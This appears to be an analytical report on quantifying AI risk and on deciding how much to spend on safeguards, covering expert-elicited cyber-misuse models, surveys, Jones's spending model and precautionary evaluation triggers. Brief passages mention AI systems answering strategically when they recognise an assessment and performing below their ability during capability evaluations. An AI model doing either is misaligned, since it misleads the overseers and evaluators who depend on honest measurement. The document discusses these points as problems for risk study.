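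The result is a distribution over expected annual harm. Its spread reflects the experts' uncertainty and excludes random variation from year to year. It can support a claim such as 90% confidence that expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion. A regulator enforcing a limit would use that percentile, but a risk-neutral buyer needs the mean.

### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts and recruited nine, who estimated the uplift for only one scenario, in which a criminal group of about ten people uses ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. Even that one model could require 50 sets of answers from each expert, because it has ten factors and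 five levels of AI capability.

For the other eight scenarios, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated the panel by answering as five invented security specialists. One human expert then checked whether all the model's uplift values were plausible.

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected harm was higher with the best AI systems of October 2025 than without AI. It was lower in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder the attackers. The experts also often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the mean.

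The mean depends on the lowest and highest possible values as well as the best guess, so it can fall even when the best guess rises. Suppose the baseline damage has a best guess of 1 million and a range of 0 to 10 million. With AI, a simulated expert raises the best guess to 1.2 million but narrows the range to 0.5 to 2 million. The mean falls from 2.3 to 1.2 million, although the expert thinks the most likely damage has gone up. A buyer shouldn't take such a fall as evidence that AI makes attacks less harmful. If the same panel gave the ranges for both cases, differences in how people express doubt would be less likely to be mistaken for differences in risk.

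Both panels estimated the ransomware scenario, so their answers can be compared directly. For probabilities of success, the simulated answers were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities, such as the number of attackers, they were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the factors are multiplied. If the estimates of attackers, attempts and damage were each 70% lower, their product would be about 1/37 of the human figure. In the actual comparison, the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated panel's.

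The human estimates were also more skewed. More than three-quarters of the simulated values in their risk distribution were below the mean. A buyer who used the median of that distribution would leave out much of the expected harm, even without replacing any of the experts.

Neither the human panel nor the simulated one is an obvious standard for judging the other. One human expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing it, and another gave the same answer at every capability level for one factor. An expert whose best guess is far from the group's should usually give a wider range, but the correlation between that distance and the width of the range averaged only 0.38 across the experts, and for one of them it was 0.08. The simulated specialists agreed with each other more than the humans did, but they all came from one language model, so their agreement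 is weak evidence that they are right.

Murray and colleagues describe the cyber results as illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They are particularly concerned about damage per attack, which probably has a fat tail, meaning that rare, extreme losses make up much of the mean. An expert's stated mean in principle includes those losses, but people find it hard to judge them intuitively.

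Suppose 999 in 1,000 successful attacks cost 0.1 million each and the other one costs 1 billion. The mean is 1.1 million, but an expert who pictures an ordinary attack will say something close to 0.1 million. A safeguard that prevents ten successful attacks a year for 5 million would appear to save only 1 million, although it saves 11 million on average. Murray and colleagues accept that their method probably underestimates total risk when tails are fat, and they recommend modelling the tail separately.

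### Where the factors share a doubt

An expert's opinion about AI often affects their estimates of all four factors in the harm formula. An expert who expects AI to help criminals a great deal will tend to give high figures for the number of attackers, their attempts, their success and the damage. The factors are then not independent, so the buyer cannot simply multiply their means.

Suppose one expert estimates that 100 attackers will each make 10 attempts a year, with a 1% success rate and damage of 0.1 million per successful attempt. Another estimates 300 attackers, 30 attempts each, a 3% success rate and damage of 0.3 million. The first expert's estimates imply annual harm of 1 million, and the second's imply 81 million. A safeguard would cost 12 million a year and remove 60% of the harm.

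| How the analyst combines the experts | Expected annual harm | Expected net saving from buying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average the two totals | 41 million | +12.6 million |
| Average each factor, then multiply | 16 million | −2.4 million |
| Geometric mean of the totals | 9 million | −6.6 million |

Murray and colleagues avoid the error in the second row by drawing every factor in a simulation run from the same expert, so one expert's high estimates aren't combined with another's low ones. The first row is correct if either expert may be right and the buyer can't tell which.

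This keeps the links between experts' answers but doesn't add links between one expert's doubts about different steps. Suppose an attack has five steps and an expert gives each a 50% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the attack has a 3.1% chance of success. Now suppose she is unsure about each step because she doesn't know whether AI tools work outside the laboratory, and she thinks it equally likely that they do or don't. If they work, each step has an 80% chance of success, and if they don't, each has a 20% chance. The average for each step is still 50%, but the chance that all five succeed is the average of 32.8% and 0.03%, or 16.4%. This is the same effect as with the two valves from one production run.

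Multiplying the probabilities can still give the correct answer if the expert estimates each step on the assumption that the earlier ones succeeded. Success at the first step is evidence that the tools work, so her figures should be 50%, 68%, 76%, 79% and 80%, which multiply to 16.4%. Under the method, experts are meant to give probabilities conditional on success at the previous step. The result depends on whether they actually raise their later estimates, which is a lot to expect from someone filling in 50 sets of answers.

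Shared doubt has the opposite effect when an attacker needs only one of several routes to work, as in a plant where either valve can cause an incident. An analyst therefore can't correct for dependence by raising every total.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop with 22 experts, calls the usual assumption that a model's parameters are independent "rarely justified". For instance, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping malware evade detection. But a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be related, and estimating all those relationships can add more uncertainty than it removes. In the SaferAI models, the relationship between the probability of success and the number of attackers is one worth estimating. Murray and colleagues expect easier attacks to attract more people, but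 they don't measure how the two parameters vary together.

### "Dissolving AI Risk"

Multiplying the probabilities of uncertain steps to estimate the chance that AI causes a catastrophe was already controversial. In his 2022 essay *Dissolving AI Risk*, Froolow used distributions instead of single figures for the steps. He reported a best estimate of 1.6% and argued that "means are misleading" when the steps are very uncertain.

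Suppose a catastrophe requires six steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 30% or 90%, independently of the others. The mean probability of each step is 60%, so the mean probability of catastrophe is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%, but the median is only 2.0%. The probability of catastrophe is 2.0% or less in 42 of the 64 equally likely combinations, and 53% in the worst one.

Commenters replied that bets and budgets should be based on the arithmetic mean of the probabilities. If a safeguard breaks even at a catastrophe probability of 3%, it is worth buying in only 22 of the 64 combinations. But a buyer who must choose today should buy it, because the mean probability across all the combinations is 4.7%. Howard's argument about the definitive number also supports buying it.

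The essay's title recalls *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why we see no other civilizations. The objection to using means holds for that question. A few combinations of assumptions give enormous numbers of civilizations, so the average number in the galaxy can be large even if ours is probably the only one. Someone who wants to know whether we are alone therefore needs the whole distribution. In the AI case, however, the product of the steps is already a probability, and its mean is the overall chance of a catastrophe.

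The replies are right about the purchase itself, but Froolow is right that the mean leaves out useful information. In the example, seven of the 64 combinations account for more than half of the 4.7%. A buyer who could find out which steps are likely to hold might avoid an unnecessary purchase, so the spread may justify research before spending. The spread also matters to anyone describing what the world is probably like.

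The choice of average may matter less than whether the doubts about the six steps are related. If one unknown fact made all six probabilities either 30% or 90%, with equal chance, the mean for each step would still be 60%, but the mean chance of catastrophe would be 26.6%. Anyone arguing for 2.0% or 4.7% would first need a reason to think that the doubts are independent.

### Surveys of AI researchers

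Surveys avoid the multiplication by asking for the probability of the final outcome. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by the research group AI Impacts. Different groups of respondents received different versions of a question about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

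| Question | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Future AI advances cause it | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are two to three times the medians. If a safeguard broke even at 12%, a buyer would decline it in every row using the medians and accept it in every row using the means. Most of the gap comes from disagreement between respondents, since each gave only one number. The arithmetic mean is again the better choice for a buyer who can't tell who is right, but it depends heavily on the highest answers, and an analyst can't question the survey respondents who gave them as they could question panel members.

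The second question describes a narrower event than the first, so that event can't be more likely, yet its median and mean estimates are higher. Part of the difference may be due to chance or the choice of respondents, but the wording probably matters too. An error of a few percentage points could change a close decision.

### A panel that considered mitigation

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see each other's reasons. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years under two scenarios. In the "business as usual" scenario, organizations and governments keep their existing practices and add no further measures against AI risks. In the other, they introduce pragmatic mitigations.

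The study defines a catastrophe as, for example, more than 1 million deaths, a loss above $100 billion, or comparable damage to institutions. That is much less severe than extinction, so the study's results can't be compared directly with those from the survey of researchers.

| Result | Business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risks with more than a 10% chance of catastrophe | 18 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
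| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | More than 10% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | Between 5% and about 10% |

The published percentages are panel means, the figures a buyer needs. Subtracting the mean for one scenario from the mean for the other gives the expected reduction without assuming that probability and effectiveness are independent. This avoids the problem with the flood alarm, whose mean effectiveness overstated its benefit. For dangerous capabilities, the reduction is less than 11.5 percentage points, so mitigation removes less than 54% of the expected probability.

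The study also scores each risk's severity from 1 to 5, but these scores are less useful for purchasing decisions. Dangerous capabilities and competition both average 3.49, even though their chances of catastrophe differ by 4.9 percentage points. If a catastrophe costs $100 billion, that difference amounts to $4.9 billion in expected loss. The steps on the scale cover losses of very different sizes, so averaging the scores gives extreme losses too little weight, much as a geometric mean does.

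A buyer can't just add up the 24 probabilities. Saeri and colleagues point out that the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If all 24 risks were independent, the figures would imply at least an 89% chance of one or more catastrophes in five years. If the same events accounted for all of them, the chance could be as low as 21.5%. A safeguard that protects against several risks would be worth very different amounts in the two cases.

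Respondents could also imagine different routes to a catastrophe, because the definition includes deaths, financial loss and political harm. The top category has no upper limit, so the mean loss would be unknown even if the probability were known exactly.

### Testing the estimates

Analysts can check a flood model against flood records, but Jackson and colleagues note that the catastrophes AI risk models describe haven't happened. Waiting for them would defeat the purpose of the models. Victims often don't report even ordinary cyberattacks, and the records rarely show whether AI helped.

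The workshop paper proposes some partial tests of a model. Analysts can vary an input to see whether the conclusion changes, or check whether the most important factors stay the same when different experts supply the numbers. A model that passes these tests is less sensitive to errors in its inputs, but its estimates could still all be too high or too low.

Uplift trials provide better evidence. They compare how well people perform a task when some have access to an AI system and others don't. Murray and colleagues would like to record their models' predictions before such trials and compare them with the results. The trials can test estimates of how likely an attack step is to succeed. They can't easily measure how many more criminals would attempt an attack or how much damage they would do, and the human and simulated panels differed most on those quantities.

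Some of those quantities may appear in security data. One of the SaferAI ransomware models predicts a large rise in attacks per criminal group once AI systems can solve every task in BountyBench, a benchmark of real software vulnerabilities. According to Murray and colleagues, the rise should be large enough for security firms to notice. If no such rise followed, that would be evidence against the model, although better defences could also be the reason.

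Testing matters even more for simulated experts. Jackson and colleagues warn of circularity, because the estimates come from the kind of system whose risk the analyst wants to measure. More capable systems might also recognize that they are taking part in an assessment and answer strategically. Because suitable human experts are scarce and expensive, the workshop participants didn't reject simulated ones, but the paper recommends combining simulated experts with human oversight. Agreement with human experts would be a weak test of simulated ones if the humans have no record of success.

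In the SaferAI method, uncertainty also guides what to study next. Murray and colleagues associate the value of information with experiments that could most change the uncertainty about the risk. In the cyber models, all four factors contributed similar amounts to that uncertainty. A buyer has a different aim, because studying a factor is worthless for a purchase if no plausible result would change the choice.

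Different models might also agree on which safeguard is best but disagree about the total harm. Jackson and colleagues consider such agreement a good sign, and it would help a company that had already fixed its budget. But it wouldn't show whether even the best safeguard is worth its price.

### The missing numbers for safeguards

These studies put far more effort into estimating the danger than into estimating what a safeguard would do or cost.

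| Input to the decision | SaferAI cyber models | Delphi study | Survey of AI researchers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of harm | Estimated for each attack step | Estimated for each risk | One overall estimate |
| Loss | Dollars per successful attack | Broad categories | No amount |
| Effectiveness | Not estimated | One set of mitigations as a whole | Not estimated |
| Cost of the safeguard | Not estimated | Not estimated | Not estimated |

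Murray and colleagues leave new defences out of the cyber models and assume that attackers have full access to the AI system's dangerous capabilities. They suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past its restrictions. A buyer should apply that factor only to the uplift, the harm that AI adds, because attackers who are kept out can still do what they did without AI. If the harm is 10 million without AI and 30 million with it, the uplift is 20 million, and restrictions that keep out 60% of attackers prevent 12 million, or 40% of the total.

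The models can help identify steps that attackers find difficult, but that isn't enough to decide where to spend. When a model simply multiplies the success rates of the required steps together, halving any one of them halves the total harm. The best step to defend is the one where a given reduction costs least, and finding it requires estimates of both cost and effectiveness. Models of how much society should spend on AI safety, such as the economist Charles Jones's, also require these two estimates.

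A buyer without an estimate of a safeguard's effectiveness can still calculate how effective it must be to justify the purchase. The safeguard that costs 12 million a year must remove 29% of the harm if the expected annual harm is 41 million, and 75% if it is 16 million. If the expected annual harm is 9 million, the safeguard would cost more than it saved even if it removed all the harm.

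## Deciding how much to spend on reducing AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) makes assumptions about how well safeguards work because estimates are missing. He concludes that in most cases a country should spend at least 1% of its GDP every year to reduce this risk, even if its people care only about their own lives.

### Jones's model

Jones imagines a society that faces a single risk of extinction from AI at the end of a period of *T* years. During the period it gives up a share *s* of GDP each year to reduce the risk. The risk that remains is

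*δ*(*s*) = (1 − *φ*)*δ*₀ + *φδ*₀ exp(−*as*), where *a* = −*T* ln(1 − *ξ*)

Here *δ*₀ is the risk with no spending, and *φ* is the fraction of it that spending could ever remove. The effectiveness of spending is *ξ*, the fraction of this removable risk that spending one year's GDP would remove. Each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before.

At Jones's central values, the risk of extinction is 1%, half of it is removable, *ξ* is 50%, and the period is ten years. Spending 10% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to one year's GDP, so it removes half of the removable risk and lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.75%.

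To value this reduction, Jones uses the value of a statistical life, which US agencies infer from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per person. The model's version of the sum has four steps:

1. $10 million is about 180 times annual consumption per person, which is $56,000.
2. A 40-year-old with 40 years to live will have only 30 left after ten years, so the figure falls to 135.
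3. Discounting at about 1% a year lowers it to 122.
4. The removable risk is half of 1%, so removing all of it is worth 0.61 times a year's consumption. Jones treats consumption and GDP as equal in the model.

He also assumes that a lost dollar hurts more as people have less to live on. The best share of GDP is then the one at which the next dollar costs as much as it gains:

(1 − *s*)⁻² = 0.61 × *a* exp(−*as*)

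The left side is the cost of spending the next dollar, and the right side is its benefit. At central values, *a* is 6.9, so the first dollar has a benefit-cost ratio of 4.2. The two sides are equal at a share of 15.8%. That figure depends on a questionable way of counting the cost, but the pattern in Jones's results is still useful.

| Change from the central values | Best share of GDP |
| --- | --- |
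| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk removable | 5.9% |
| *ξ* of 20% | 7.2% |
| *ξ* of 80% | 12.5% |

A higher risk always raises the best budget, but higher effectiveness raises it only up to a point. If spending hardly works, most of it is wasted, and if it works very well, a small budget is enough.

### One budget when the inputs are uncertain

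Jones treats these inputs as uncertain. He runs 10 million simulations, drawing the risk evenly between 0% and 2%, the removable fraction between 0% and 100%, *ξ* between 0% and 99%, the value of life between $5 million and $15 million, and the period between 5 and 20 years. For each draw he calculates the best share of GDP to spend.

| Simulation | Mean of the best shares | Runs in which it is zero | Runs in which it is at least 1% |
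| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main version | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| One future generation also counts | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Risk drawn between 0% and 10% | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

These figures are from the March 2025 draft. The central optimum was already 15.8% in Jones's January draft. The abstract of Jones's published chapter still includes the conclusion about 1% of GDP. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, still reports an average of slightly over 8% and an optimum of zero in about a third of the runs.

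The 8.1% is the average budget across runs in which society learns the risk and the effectiveness of spending first, then spends the right amount. A real government has to choose one budget without knowing the risk or the effectiveness, so it should choose the one with the best average result across all runs.

Even when only the risk is uncertain, averaging the best budgets for each possible risk gives a different answer from finding the best single budget. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be zero or 2%. The best budgets in the two cases are zero and 23.2%, which average 11.6%. But the benefit of any given budget is proportional to the risk, so a government that must choose now should act as if the risk were 1% and spend 15.8%.

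The removable fraction and the value of life also multiply the benefit. If they are independent of each other and of everything else, only their means matter. But the most dangerous AI might also be the hardest to make safe, and then the means would not be enough. If the risk were equally likely to be 0.5% with 80% of it removable, or 1.5% with 20% removable, the means would still be 1% and 50%, but the average removable risk would fall from 0.5% to 0.35%.

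Effectiveness is different because it enters through an exponential. Suppose *ξ* is equally likely to be 10% or 90% instead of a known 50%.

| Spending per year for ten years | Removable risk removed if *ξ* is 50% | Average removed if *ξ* is 10% or 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% of GDP | 29% | 37% |
| 10% of GDP | 50% | 50% |
| 20% of GDP | 75% | 59% |

Uncertainty about how well spending works raises the expected value of a small budget and lowers that of a large one. At 5% of GDP, the gain if spending works very well outweighs the loss if it barely works. At 20%, extra money achieves little in either case, because if spending works very well, almost all the removable risk is already gone. Both effects follow from Jensen's inequality, since the curve bends one way for totals below a year's GDP and the other way above that.

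To find the best single budget with Jones's even spread of *ξ* from 0% to 99%, replace the benefit of the next dollar with its average:

(1 − *s*)⁻² = 0.61 × *E*[*a* exp(−*as*)]

At zero spending, the average of *a* is 9.5 instead of 6.9, so the first dollar's benefit-cost ratio rises from 4.2 to 5.8. But the average benefit falls faster as spending grows, and it equals the cost at about 11.9% of GDP. If the length of the period also varies as in Jones's simulations, optimal spending is about 10.6%. Neither figure appears in his paper; both come from solving his condition again with the averaging done first. The same calculation with *ξ* fixed at 50% gives his 15.8%.

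The mean of *ξ* is almost the same in both cases (49.5% and 50%), so the spread causes nearly all of the difference between them. It strengthens the case for spending something but lowers the best amount from 15.8% to 11.9%. It doesn't reverse the decision to spend, because the first dollar is well worth spending either way. That conclusion no longer holds when the full cost is counted.

### Counting ten years of costs

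Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 1.58 years' GDP. Jones values removing all of the removable risk at only 0.61 years' GDP, and this budget removes two-thirds of it, for a benefit of about 0.41 years' GDP. A selfish society would therefore pay almost four times what it gains.

The mismatch seems to come from the units. Jones defines effectiveness by treating one year's GDP as a tenth of what society produces over the period, but he values life in years of consumption as if the whole period's output were one year's. He therefore compares the benefit of ten years of spending with the cost of one.

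A check in dollars gives the same result. Giving up 1% of one year's consumption costs a person $560. At 50% effectiveness, this spending removes 0.69% of the removable risk, which lowers the chance of death by about 0.0035 percentage points. That reduction is worth about $235 if the person's remaining life is worth about $6.8 million, the value after steps 2 and 3. The ratio of benefit to cost is therefore 0.42, a tenth of the 4.2 in Jones's condition, so the first dollar isn't worth spending.

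Jones handles the cost better in his introduction, where he spreads a willingness to pay of more than one year's GDP over 10 to 20 years. That gives 5% to 10% of GDP a year, before adjusting for how effective the spending is.

With a ten-year period, correcting the cost has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. His 15.8% would therefore be correct for a risk of 10%, and his 8.3% for a risk of 5%. The table shows the corrected results with and without the spread in effectiveness.

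| | *ξ* known to be 50% | *ξ* anywhere from 0% to 99% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit-cost ratio of the first dollar at a 1% risk | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Lowest risk at which any spending is worthwhile | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| Best share of GDP at a 2% risk | 0% | 0.8% |
| Best share of GDP at a 5% risk | 8.3% | 6.4% |

If the risk is 2%, a government that is sure *ξ* is 50% should spend nothing, but uncertainty about *ξ* is enough to raise the best budget to 0.8% of GDP a year, about $250 billion in the United States. If the risk is 5%, uncertainty about *ξ* lowers the best budget.

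Jones's larger point still holds if the risk is high enough. If the effectiveness of spending is known, a risk of about 2.6% over the decade justifies spending 1% of GDP a year. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median risk of 5% and higher means, but these estimates covered a century or had no end date, so it isn't clear how much of that risk falls in the next ten years. Concern for people not yet born also strengthens the case for spending. Jones shows that counting one future generation triples the value of survival, and at a 1% risk this would raise the best share of GDP to spend from zero to about 2.7%.

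*The Economics of p(doom)*, which summarizes a separate model by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, also finds that even a low probability of extinction justifies very large spending on safety. In some cases, the model's representative person would prefer that nobody develop transformative AI.

### Objections to the model

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, thinks Jones's core conclusion "seems incontrovertible" but points out that Jones doesn't say who would do the spending. That matters because a company or country acting alone pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit. The value placed on life matters as much as the risk. According to Gans, in *I think we will be ok*, Chevalier also inferred a value of life closer to $750,000 from what society spends on protection from asteroids. At that value, the first dollar spent on reducing AI risk would be worthwhile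 only if the risk of extinction were above about 31%. But society may spend little on asteroids out of neglect, in which case that spending is weak evidence of what people would pay if they thought about the danger.

In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, a second discussant, the economist Lashkari, praises the attempt to answer the question with so little data but questions nearly every part of the framework. He asks whether a planner who doesn't trust any single probability should use the maxmin rule, which ranks options by their worst plausible result. Under that rule, the amount spent depends on what the planner distrusts. If only the risk is uncertain and could be as high as 5%, the planner spends 8.3% of GDP. If it is also plausible that safety spending achieves nothing, the planner spends nothing, just as the maxmin buyer rejected an unproven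 safeguard.

Jones's model also leaves out learning, since society sets its budget once for the whole period. Lashkari points to Acemoglu and Lensman's model, in which society learns about the danger while it adopts the technology, and suggests a version in which spending and information develop together.

In the corrected model, safety spending at a 1% risk is worthwhile only if *ξ* is above 81%. Under Jones's even spread, the chance of that is about 19%, so a government that must commit today should spend nothing. If it could first learn *ξ* exactly, it would spend only when *ξ* was above 81%. The expected gain from learning *ξ* first is about 0.8% of one year's GDP, or some $240 billion in the United States. This is an upper limit on the value of real studies, but it could still justify a large research programme on which safeguards work, even at a level of risk where a full safety programme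 would not be worthwhile.

Lashkari also doubts that safety spending can be separated from AI development, because most of the proposed measures he considers would affect both. If a safeguard delays a useful system, the lost benefits should count against it. If safety research makes systems more useful, it may recover part of its cost but also bring powerful systems sooner. Jones takes the growth of AI as given, so his *s* includes neither effect. For scale, Lashkari puts investment in AI at about 1% of US GDP, and spending on climate change at 0.6% to 1.2%.

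His doubts about the risk estimate are less specific. He lists possible biases in the survey of AI researchers, such as overconfidence and the framing of the questions, and quotes critics who think the survey was designed from the point of view of people already worried about extinction. He adds that AI could cause catastrophes in which nobody dies, such as mass unemployment or an extreme concentration of power, and the cost of these can't be calculated using a value of life.

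### A smaller package with larger effects

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, evaluate a fixed list of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people and, from published estimates, put the risk from these three sources at about 1.85% over ten years. They argue that the measures pass an ordinary cost-benefit test without any appeal to future generations:

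1. The measures cost less than $400 billion over the decade.
2. They reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.
3. At least five in nine people would die in such a catastrophe, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
4. At $7 million a life, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
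5. Discounting it at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion.

The package breaks even if it reduces the risk by 0.062 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is more realistic, which puts the ratio of benefit to cost above 5. With a higher value of life and a discount rate of 3%, the ratio rises above 20.

Uncertainty around the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk doesn't change the decision here, because the package is fixed and its benefit is proportional to the reduction, so only the average reduction matters. Shulman and Thornley estimate that average. They imagine a large set of worlds that differ in everything people are unsure of, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That figure already accounts for doubt about whether the measures work, so a critic who wants to reverse the decision has to argue for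 a lower one.

Shulman and Thornley's result conflicts with the corrected version of Jones's model, in which no spending is worthwhile at a 1% risk. The main reason is that they assume spending is much more effective, with $400 billion, about 1.3% of one year's US GDP, reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points. In Jones's central case, the same amount would reduce the risk by about 0.0045 points, less than a twentieth as much. Neither figure is based on measurement. Jones takes 50% as a midpoint, and Shulman and Thornley defend 0.1 points as a conservative estimate.

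The case for spending on AI is also weaker than the case for the whole package. Their itemized costs come to about $320 billion, of which AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion. Much of the rest would go to defences against pandemics, and they show that COVID-19 alone could justify that spending. The pandemic cost the United States about $16 trillion, so cutting the annual chance of a similar one by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. There is no comparable record of AI disasters. On the same cautious assumptions, spending $10 billion on AI would need about a 1-in-65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe to be worthwhile. That seems a modest requirement, but the package as a whole could be worth its cost even if the AI spending were not.

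More expert opinion may not settle the matter soon. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) consulted 24 US experts for *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, a study for the research organization RAND, because the effectiveness of legal and policy measures remains uncertain. A RAND report of October 2025, listed on RAND's *September 11 2001 Terrorist Attacks* page, instead uses a break-even approach to examine what must be true for the benefits of prevention, mitigation and response to justify their costs.

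Counting losses from smaller incidents lowers how effective a safety programme must be to justify its cost. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, RAND's Brian Jackson (2026) expects damaging AI incidents to become a normal cost of using the technology, with plausible losses ranging from millions to billions of dollars. He argues that companies and countries should judge AI by the benefits left after those losses. If such incidents cost the United States $10 billion a year, a ten-year programme costing $10 billion in total would pay for itself by preventing a tenth of those losses, even without counting any catastrophes it prevented. Analysts could also eventually use records of recurring incidents to check whether the programme worked.

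### Acting on what a developer can't rule out

AI developers sometimes act on a risk without waiting for an estimate of its expected cost. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking ability, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*). In September, OpenAI classified the model as Critical in *Path to Astra*.

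This kind of rule depends on the upper end of an estimate, so a wide spread can trigger it. Suppose a developer scores a model's hacking ability and considers any score above 80 critical. The developer's best estimate is 60, with normally distributed error. Extra controls cost 10 million and would prevent an average loss of 200 million if the model is critical. The controls break even on expected cost if there is a 5% chance that the model is critical. The precautionary developer in the table adopts them whenever that chance is above 1%.

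| Standard deviation of the score | Chance that the model is critical | Expected-cost developer | Precautionary developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.003% | No controls | No controls |
| 10 | 2.3% | No controls | Controls |
| 15 | 9.1% | Controls | Controls |

The mean score is 60 in every row, but both developers change their decisions as the spread grows. The expected-cost developer decides by the mean loss, which rises with the chance of a score above 80. The precautionary and expected-cost developers disagree only in the middle row, where the controls cost 10 million and prevent an average loss of 4.6 million.

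That disagreement also depends on the size of the loss. If a critical model would cause an average loss of 1 billion, the break-even chance is 1%, and the two rules are the same. A developer that acts on small chances may be using a different rule, or it may believe that the damage would be enormous. It would help to know which, because a developer that never states a probability or a loss can justify almost any control, or the lack of one, by what it can or can't rule out.

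### When to evaluate first

An evaluation of the model is worth buying if it saves more on average than it costs, including the cost of any delay. The two developers value the same evaluation differently because they would make different decisions without it.

In the middle row, an exact evaluation is worth 4.3 million to the expected-cost developer, who would otherwise accept the 2.3% risk without controls. It is worth 9.8 million to the precautionary developer, who would otherwise pay for the controls, because it has a 97.7% chance of showing that they are unnecessary. Precautionary triggers therefore give developers a stronger reason to test, as long as a lack of evidence doesn't count as ruling out the danger.

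Real evaluations miss some capabilities because the testers may not find the best way to use the model, or the model may perform below its ability. Suppose an evaluation never raises a false alarm but clears some critical models by mistake, and the starting chance is 9.1%, as in the bottom row.

| Critical models cleared by mistake | Chance that a cleared model is critical | Value to the expected-cost developer | Value to the precautionary developer |
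| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 2.0% | 5.6 million | 0 |
| 10% | 0.99% | 7.4 million | 7.4 million |

An evaluation that misses one critical model in five is good enough for the expected-cost developer, who can drop the controls once the chance is below 5%. The precautionary developer would keep the controls after either result, so the evaluation is useless to them. They should pay for an evaluation only if it misses no more than about one critical model in ten, and might do better to pay extra for a more thorough one than to buy a cheap one.

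The developer also has to decide whether to use the controls while the evaluation runs. If the controls cost 10 million a year and the loss is equally likely to occur at any time in that year, using them during the two-month evaluation costs 1.7 million. At a 9.1% chance of the loss, they prevent an average loss of 3.0 million over those two months, so the developer should adopt them at once and remove them if the model passes. At 2.3%, they prevent only 0.8 million, so the developer should test first if the decision is based on expected cost.
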